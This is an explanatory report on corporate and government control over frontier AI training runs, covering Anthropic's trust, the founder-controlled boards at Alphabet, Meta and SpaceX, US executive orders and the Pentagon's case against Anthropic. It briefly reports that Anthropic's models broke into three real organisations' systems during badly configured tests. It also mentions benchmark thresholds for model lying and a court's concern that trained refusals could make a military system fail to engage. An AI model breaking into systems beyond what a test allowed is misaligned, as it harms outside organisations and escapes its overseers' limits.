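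### The pause of summer 2026

Anthropic had already interrupted some of its work that summer. On 23 July, it halted external evaluations of its models' cyber abilities. A week later, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks before resuming most of them, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

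An RL environment is a set of tasks, together with the software and tools a model uses to attempt them and the scoring of its attempts. A task might be to correct a spreadsheet or to attack a network. A company can remove the dangerous environments from a run and continue with the others. Anthropic's pause was therefore narrower than OpenAI's in August, which covered all RL training on its latest models intended for deployment. It was also more precise, since stopping spreadsheet exercises would have done little to prevent another break-in, but it depended on staff correctly identifying which environments were dangerous.

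Kaplan and Amodei probably approved the pause, because the RSP had long given them responsibility for such training decisions. Engineers or security staff may have stopped the first environments before either man was involved. No published account describes a vote by the board or its safety committee, or any request from the trustees. It is also unclear whether the directors learned about the break-ins before or after the decision to halt evaluations.

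The pause lasted weeks, so Anthropic, like OpenAI in September, had time to consult its directors before restarting, but it has not shown that it consulted them.

### Is the trust too weak?

Critics doubted the trust's power long before the listing. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had never publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything its stockholders opposed. Even acting in good faith, the people who designed the trust could easily have made it too weak to resist people with enormous sums at stake.

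The prospectus answers part of this criticism. Outsiders now know much more about the trust's rights and who can defeat it, and investors who buy Class A shares cannot take its seats away. The trustees' dependence on insiders remains a weakness. They need Anthropic's managers for information, its nominating committee for the seventh seat and, if thezvi is right, the continued tolerance of founders and employees.

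The trustees may also lack the expertise to challenge a technical decision. One of the first trustees was the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but he left in 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). None of the four in office in October 2026 became known for AI safety research. Thezvi describes the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members could recognise a dishonest chief executive or a conflict of interest, but they might struggle to tell whether an RL run had adequate monitoring.

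Defenders of the trust can reply that nobody should expect it to fight management in public, because the power to elect directors works mostly through who is chosen. If trustees appoint directors who take safety seriously, those directors can question a plan early, and executives may drop ideas they expect the board to reject. Shareholders in ordinary companies influence managers in much the same way, although they seldom vote a board out. Trustees would have to remove a director over a training run only after these quieter methods had failed.

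The failsafe is also defensible. Trustees who choose their own successors can make mistakes, and if no one could overrule them, a handful of people could do lasting damage to a company that may be handling very dangerous technology. The threshold for overruling them is hard to set. It should be low enough to correct a trust that has gone badly wrong, but too high for people who simply want to train a model the trustees oppose.

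Quiet influence, however, is almost impossible to distinguish from no influence. OpenAI's Zico Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested delays to models. Nobody has given similar evidence about Anthropic's trust, which is not known to have blocked a run, delayed a release or removed a director. Such evidence might emerge if Anthropic faced a lawsuit like Musk's against OpenAI. Head Topics reports that Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

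Over several years, the trustees can change who sits on Anthropic's board and therefore what sort of chief executive the company has. They have much less chance of stopping a particular training run that the founders want, because a run can finish within weeks and the trustees may first have to persuade a director they cannot replace.

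## Google, Meta and xAI: boards under controlling shareholders

Larry Page and Sergey Brin at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX hold enough votes to choose their companies' boards. SpaceX absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of Grok, in early 2026. None of these founders has to share the power to elect directors with a trust or foundation, whereas Anthropic's founders, who also have extra votes, share it with a trust.

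### How extra votes control a board

All three companies have two main classes of voting shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and the founders keep most of the Class B shares, which carry ten. Alphabet also pays its employees in Class C shares, which carry no votes, so it can issue more stock without weakening the founders' control.

| Company | Controlling shareholders | Share of votes | Date |
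|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | 27.4% and 25.3% | April 2026 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 61% | May 2026 |
| SpaceX | Musk | 85.1% | May 2026, before its share sale |

The Alphabet figures come from Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The figure for Zuckerberg is an estimate. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his voting share at more than 61%. Meta's (2026) reported turnout for its May meeting implies nearly the same number, since he owns almost all of the Class B stock. Axios's *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) puts Musk's control at 85.1%, and Fortune (2026) puts it at 79%. Either figure gives him a secure majority.

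Page and Brin's Class B shares make up about 6% of all Alphabet shares but carry nearly 53% of the votes. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* say that directors are elected by a majority of the votes present at the annual meeting, so the two founders can choose the whole board if they agree. If they disagreed over a training run, outside investors could decide the matter, whereas Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at xAI don't need anyone else's votes.

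A controlling shareholder cannot order the directors to approve a run. Directors owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, so they could lawfully refuse. But Alphabet's directors stand for election every year, and shareholders can remove them with or without cause. The directors might block a run for a few months before the founders replaced them. That delay would be longer than a 29-day run, but the founders could start the same run under the new board.

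SpaceX's directors have even less power. SpaceX told investors that Musk can elect a majority of the board through his Class B shares alone, and investingLive (2026) reports that he owns 93.6% of that class. According to Fortune, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, so his removal would require his own votes. SpaceX's directors therefore cannot remove him as OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in 2023. Musk is also the chief technical officer, according to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), so an engineer with doubts about a training run would be taking them to the person who controls the board.

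Alphabet's board argues that the founders' votes provide stability and let the company plan for the long term. That could also help with safety, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss could cancel a profitable training run and make the decision last. OpenAI's directors probably could not have done so in 2023. Fund overseers made the opposite case about SpaceX in a letter quoted by Fortune, objecting that other shareholders carry most of the economic risk while Musk silences them. The same objection applies to dangerous training, because nobody inside the company could overrule a founder who misjudged the danger.

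### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, worried about who would control the technology they hoped to build, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the sale. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure.

DeepMind's leaders told employees in 2017 that they planned to separate from Google. They considered a legal form used by nonprofits, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google ended talks about the separation in the spring of 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that May, and DeepMind remained a subsidiary.

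DeepMind's founders had scientific prestige and could have threatened to leave, but they had little financial leverage. The laboratory lost £477 million in 2019 and relied on its parent for money and computing power. Even an independent DeepMind would have needed a supplier of chips, so Google could still have prevented a large run by refusing to provide them. Independence would mainly have given DeepMind the right to refuse work that Google wanted. In 2023 Google instead merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis.

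### Who decides at Google DeepMind today

Google DeepMind's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026. The framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. These levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Once a model reaches one, Google DeepMind may release it only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable.

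Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not say who decides. Its governance section, one short paragraph, says that responsibilities are "clearly defined" but does not define them. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

The requirements for training are much less strict than those for release. The company may keep developing a model that has reached a critical level if it thinks the model's weights are secure enough. It can base that judgment on its security matching what other developers provide for similar models. It has to show that its other safeguards work only before releasing the model or, for some risks, before using it internally in a high-risk way.

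The most advanced level in Google DeepMind's framework describes a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost. The framework warns that such a model could be catastrophic in the wrong hands and recommends exceptionally strong security. But Google DeepMind could keep training it without a review of any other safeguard, as long as it considered the security adequate. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level is stricter as written.

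Google DeepMind promises a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment, which may be too late to prevent most of the training. The company says it also manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", which lets its own staff decide when to run earlier checks.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so the forum may be the unnamed governance function. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research and projects against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams behind them. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King co-chair it. Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council. The published descriptions of the two councils do not mention a power to veto training runs.

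Alphabet's board says it regularly discusses AI strategy and has ultimate responsibility for overseeing AI risk. Some directors also sit with senior Google managers on the AGI Futures Council, which makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. Neither role requires managers to ask the directors before training or releasing a model. The board's Executive Committee, made up of Page, Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai, could in principle act faster than the full board, but it did not meet in 2025.

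### The shareholder vote on AI oversight

In June 2026 a Canadian church pension fund and other investors proposed that the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board formally oversee the responsible development and deployment of AI, especially risks to human rights. The directors opposed the proposal, arguing that the full board already did this and that broad committee mandates kept the board flexible.

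*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that the proposal received 461 million votes, or 3.73%. It would have failed even without the founders' extra votes. If every Class B vote went against it, as the article assumes, only about 11.5% of the remaining votes supported it. A request for a report on how Alphabet oversees the data it uses for AI received 12.21% overall and an estimated 37.6% without Class B. The founders' votes did defeat a proposal for one vote per share, which received 31.10% overall but an estimated 96% without Class B.

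The AI oversight proposal is unlikely to have led Alphabet to create its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, although the same article suggests it did. In the proposal, the sponsors complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' duties that month, so they seem to have been reacting to the reorganisation. The new committee met only once in 2025. If the proposal had passed, directors would have had to review AI policy, but managers could still have started a training run without their consent.

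Meta's investors voted on similar proposals in May, including one for reporting on AI data risks and another for one vote per share, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Barchart (2026) reported that shareholders rejected the outside proposals. Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes, so he could have defeated any of them on his own.

### Meta's promise to stop and the Muse delay

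In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if the company could not reduce the danger, which is a more direct promise about training than Google DeepMind has made. A model reaches this threshold if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack, such as spreading a biological weapon. At the lower "high" threshold, Meta would not release the model but could continue working on it.

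Meta's framework left the decisions to managers and gave the board no vote. Research and product teams would review the remaining risk, and a leadership team would then ask for more tests, demand further safeguards or approve the release. Zuckerberg can overrule that team as chief executive, and he can replace directors who side with it, so Meta's promise to stop depends largely on him.

Zuckerberg allowed at least one delay in 2026. ETV Bharat reported in September that he said Meta had postponed the launch of one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the AI industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had an interest in showing that companies could restrain themselves. His account gives no indication that Meta interrupted training, and it does not make clear whether he ordered the delay or accepted a recommendation from his staff.

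The delay is still evidence that safety concerns can reach the person with the power to act on them. Meta's investors could not have forced Zuckerberg to release the model sooner, nor could anyone have made him delay it.

### What xAI's rules leave out

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 relied on numerical tests. One condition for deployment was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. Another target was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, for example about biological weapons. xAI also planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks, and said it might shut a system down completely in an emergency.

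Clear numbers make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, although a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass. The larger gap is that the tests apply to a model that already exists, and the framework does not name anyone who must approve a training run before it starts. An employee responsible for biological risks could presumably object, but would have no stated right to stop the run.

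The provisions on SpaceX's Class B stock determine who elects directors and who can remove Musk, but none of them requires a training run to go before the board. SpaceX also qualifies for the same stock-exchange exemption as Anthropic, so its board could legally have few directors from outside the company who are able to question Musk.

### Paying for the computing power

How much to spend on computing power is the training decision that most clearly reaches these boards. SpaceX's capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to the filing quoted in *SpaceX S-1 Filing*. That was about three-quarters of its total capital spending and more than seven times the amount for its space business.

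The companies disclose more about their spending than about how it was approved. American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign a prospectus like SpaceX's, so most of SpaceX's directors formally endorsed a document that disclosed the spending. Their signatures do not show that they debated the spending or voted on it in advance. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told shareholders that the board oversees long-term investment, including in AI infrastructure. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025, 74% more than the year before. A board would normally approve budgets of this size, but neither company's filing describes a vote on a particular model.

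As at Anthropic, a board vote on computing power covers general capacity rather than a particular training run. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic, so chips SpaceX paid for can train a competitor's models under that competitor's safety rules. Alphabet's data centres serve Search, YouTube and cloud customers as well as Google DeepMind.

Dina Powell McCormick left Meta's board to join its management team and now helps lead Meta Compute, the group responsible for the company's data centres. Her experience as a director should help managers explain their plans to the board, but her departure also removed a director who might have questioned those plans from outside management.

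No public board minute, company filing or testimony appears to show a director of Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX stopping a training run against management's wishes. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because no lawsuit has revealed as much about these three boards as Musk's did about OpenAI's. The board committees envisaged in the White House accord, which all three companies signed in September 2026, may leave a better record. For now, the directors most able to stop a run are the founders, and Zuckerberg or Musk could cancel one without the rest of the board.

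## From compulsory reports on training to voluntary review before release in the United States

For about a year, the US government had a legal right to be told about large training runs before they began. It gave up that right in January 2025, and it never had the right to block a run. Since then, federal officials have mostly dealt with finished or nearly finished models, which they test under voluntary agreements with companies.

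### The reporting duty of 2023

In Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could also seriously threaten security. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center describes as a Cold War–era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. One of those powers is to demand information from businesses.

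The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which Commerce could change. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The 100,000 chips in the earlier worked example would reach the biological threshold in 42 minutes, for roughly $175,000, so the reporting duty could have applied to fairly small research groups as well as the largest AI companies.

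Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they secured them, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 FLOP per second had to disclose its location and computing power. The example's 100,000 H100s have that peak, so their owner would have had to report them even before planning a run.

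The order required this information "on an ongoing basis" and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring it from companies. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies notify it every quarter of any run above 10^26 FLOP, or any large new cluster, under way or planned for the next six months. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. Officials would have heard in advance about any run planned more than a quarter ahead, but a company could have decided on a 29-day run just after one report and finished it before the next.

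The order would not have let officials block a training run even if the company had reported it on time. It set no safety standard for a run to meet and no waiting period after a report, so a company could start training the same day it reported. Biden left stronger rules for later, asking the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training" of models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

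President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had not finalized its quarterly reporting rule, and the duty to report lapsed.

### The testers who stayed

The Biden administration had also been building a system for testing models, and much of it survived. Executive Order 14110 called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's main contact for AI companies. Within 180 days the institute was to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would run classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the Energy Department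 would test for nuclear and radiological risks. In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce to bring together specialists from these and other agencies.

The institute had signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, that August. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a move away from using national security as a pretext for regulation. The institute's work hardly changed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

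In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do. CAISI can use classified facilities and borrow evaluators from other agencies.

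CAISI can therefore learn a lot about a model, but it has no veto and no permanent basis in law. It is also exposed to politics. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost his job as its director after four days. The *Washington Post*, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that White House officials had worried about his links to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

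*Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Value The Markets) reports that in June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) reports that testing continued and that the results now stay inside the government. Both outlets are minor. If they are right, a company's outside directors can no longer look up a bad result and have to rely on managers to tell them about it.

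### The order of June 2026, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. Much of the order concerns the government's own cyber defences, but Section 3 deals with frontier models. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

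Clause (a) creates the category of "covered frontier model". The NSA's director sets the threshold using a classified set of cyber capability tests, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The clause does not mention CAISI. The order gives CAISI's parent department only a consulting role, through NIST, while the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security lead.

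A threshold based on capability can cover a dangerous model trained with little computing power, which could have escaped notice under the 2023 order. But it applies later, because the NSA cannot test a model's hacking skills until the model exists, whereas a company can work out how many FLOP a run will use before it starts.

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), developers can ask whether a model "under development" is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and banking. The order places the 30 days before this limited release, although press reports often describe them as coming before public release. A company could train another model of the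 size in the worked example while officials examined the first.

In clause (c), Trump denied that the section authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The denial covers development as well as release, so officials cannot use the section to license training. However, it applies only to that section, and Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

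Trump gave up little by promising not to create a licence. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed one without relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new law from Congress. It expects courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

### The draft Trump would not sign

The White House considered a stricter order. In late April, officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which relays the *New York Times*. One option was a formal government review of all new models before release. Some officials preferred to give the government early access to models without the power to block their release.

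Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. The draft reportedly asked developers to share covered models for up to 90 days before release, three times the final order's limit. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that Trump reportedly changed his mind after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) adds that other technology leaders reportedly called him too. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) says the reported reason was fear that the draft would hold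 back American companies competing with Chinese models.

These accounts are second-hand, and Trump's remark confirms only that he disliked something in the draft. But the accounts agree on the sequence of events and suggest that a few well-placed people got the review window cut by two-thirds in 12 days. The review itself remained, and Arnold & Porter concludes that its "core architecture" survived. Commerce had handled the 2024 reporting rule more slowly and openly, publishing a draft and inviting comments from anyone.

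### A framework that nobody outside may read

The order set a deadline of 1 August for the classified tests and the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that a White House official said the framework was ready on time and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The administration decided not to publish the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished on 13 October.

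Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed sources familiar with White House meetings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which of its employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing at that stage is more reliable, because further training can change a model a great deal, but it leaves officials little chance to influence the training.

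The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is an odd gap for a security review, because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies of an open model the way it can withdraw a closed one. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia and a prominent supporter of open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). No report shows that he asked for the exclusion.

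The White House has not published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. xAI is not among them, although it signed an agreement with CAISI in May. Less advanced developers will probably be left out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' fears that the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who wants a civilian agency to take over oversight, told Nolan's outlet that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

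Keeping the tests secret serves a reasonable purpose, since publishing them would help developers train models to pass and show attackers what the NSA worries about. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part and what happens after a bad result. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, objected that the public would not learn the criteria or the reasons for any decision.

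### Which models were tested, and was anything delayed?

The clearest case of a delay came in June 2026, before the framework existed, when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 to the public. The White House offices for cyber and science policy pressed for a phased release instead, according to *The Information*, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. After OpenAI shared its plans with senior officials, Lutnick called Altman to warn against going ahead unless more agencies agreed.

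OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration gave what Axios called a "green light" on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day. Altman said on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The June order mentions choosing trusted partners together, but does not provide for officials to decide when everyone else gets the model.

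*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said in July it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. No delay has been reported. The best-known model reviewed since the framework was completed is OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had already slowed Astra's development on its own, and a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. In early September Altman confirmed that officials had reviewed the model and called the process productive. The public does not know how long officials had the model, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

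The table shows how far back towards the start of training each measure reaches.

| Measure | Earliest decision point it reaches | Must companies take part? | Can officials refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order: cluster reports | Buying computing power | Yes, until January 2025 | No |
| 2023 order: model reports | Starting training | Yes, until January 2025 | No |
| CAISI agreements | Release, usually | No | No |
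| 2026 order: asking whether a model is covered | Continuing training | No | No |
| 2026 order: 30-day access | Release to trusted partners | No | No |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Public release | Officially not | In effect, for 13 days |

### How voluntary is the review?

Critics on the left and right argue that companies have no real choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic were a warning to every other developer of what might happen if it refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

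The GPT-5.6 case supports them, since OpenAI publicly disliked the arrangement and accepted it anyway. But fear of export controls cannot be the whole explanation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Companies also have their own reasons to want a review. Government testers may know about attacks that a company's staff have never seen, and a developer whose model later causes damage will be glad to have had it checked. Altman said the Astra review was not mandatory, "But we of course did it" (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Astra*). He could have meant that OpenAI felt pressure to accept the review or that it thought the review was sensible.

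Companies that want federal contracts have less freedom to refuse testing, because the government can require as a customer what it can only request as a regulator. In May the White House was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI has also been working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government. If agencies made such tests a condition of sale, a company that refused them would lose the government as a customer.

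The government is becoming a more valuable customer. Three days after signing the June order, Trump directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. He also told them to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency can hardly do that without examining the model, so a company that declined the voluntary review might face similar questions when selling to the government.

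Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that the government is prepared to use its buying power against a developer, although the dispute was not over a refusal to be tested. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk over limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI, which was in force throughout, did not protect it. No frontier developer is known to have declined a review outright, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. A company with few federal customers would have fewer contracts to lose, but it would be just as exposed to export controls.

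All this pressure applies when a company wants to release or sell something. Under the June order, the 30 days count back from a planned release to partners, so a company that keeps a new model for its own researchers has no date to count from, even if they are using the model to help build its successor.

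## The US government's orders to Anthropic in 2026

The US government tried to compel Anthropic twice in 2026. In February the Pentagon threatened to force the company to supply its Claude models without two limits on military use, and banned the models from defence work when Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Both measures targeted finished models, but the legal arguments behind them could also affect what a company trains and who may work on it.

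### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. Anthropic held a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. That September, the department insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In a court petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

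In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in all its AI contracts within 180 days. He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to agree. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to obtain its software even if it refused. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, pointed out that it was hard to call Claude a risk to the military's supply chain while also arguing that the military needed it so much that the government had to compel its supply.

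Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the second threat by the deadline. On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

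Anthropic could survive losing a $200 million contract, which was small compared with its commitments to cloud suppliers. The ban on contractors using Claude in Pentagon work could cost the company more, because it gave contractors a reason to avoid Claude. They could still use it for other customers, but they would have to keep it separate from their Pentagon work.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to suspend the other while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). Anthropic therefore remained excluded from defence contracts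 but could keep working with other agencies, MeriTalk reported.

Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August. The statute in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she held that it did not cover a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

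The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can manipulate a product without meaning any harm. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in a current overseas operation.

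Katsas relied heavily on Anthropic's control over training. He wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both passages. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could treat ordinary safety training as a reason to exclude any of them.

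The court did not order Anthropic to retrain Claude, and the company may still sell it to other customers. But a developer that wants defence work now has a strong incentive to train its models to suit the Pentagon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that contractors would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the law to stop foreign saboteurs, not to be used against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

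The evidence against Anthropic was also weaker than the majority's conclusion might suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Still, a military commander has good reason to worry about a system that might refuse an order, and a refusal that comes from training is harder to predict than one written into a contract.

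Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force until a court or the department changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to keep complying with it despite Anthropic's victory in California.

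### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to train a model?

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how the Act applies to Claude. Some experts told the Associated Press that this use would be unprecedented (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). President Biden had based his reporting requirement on a section of the Act that only lets the government gather information. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Hegseth had in mind Title I, which lets the president direct production.

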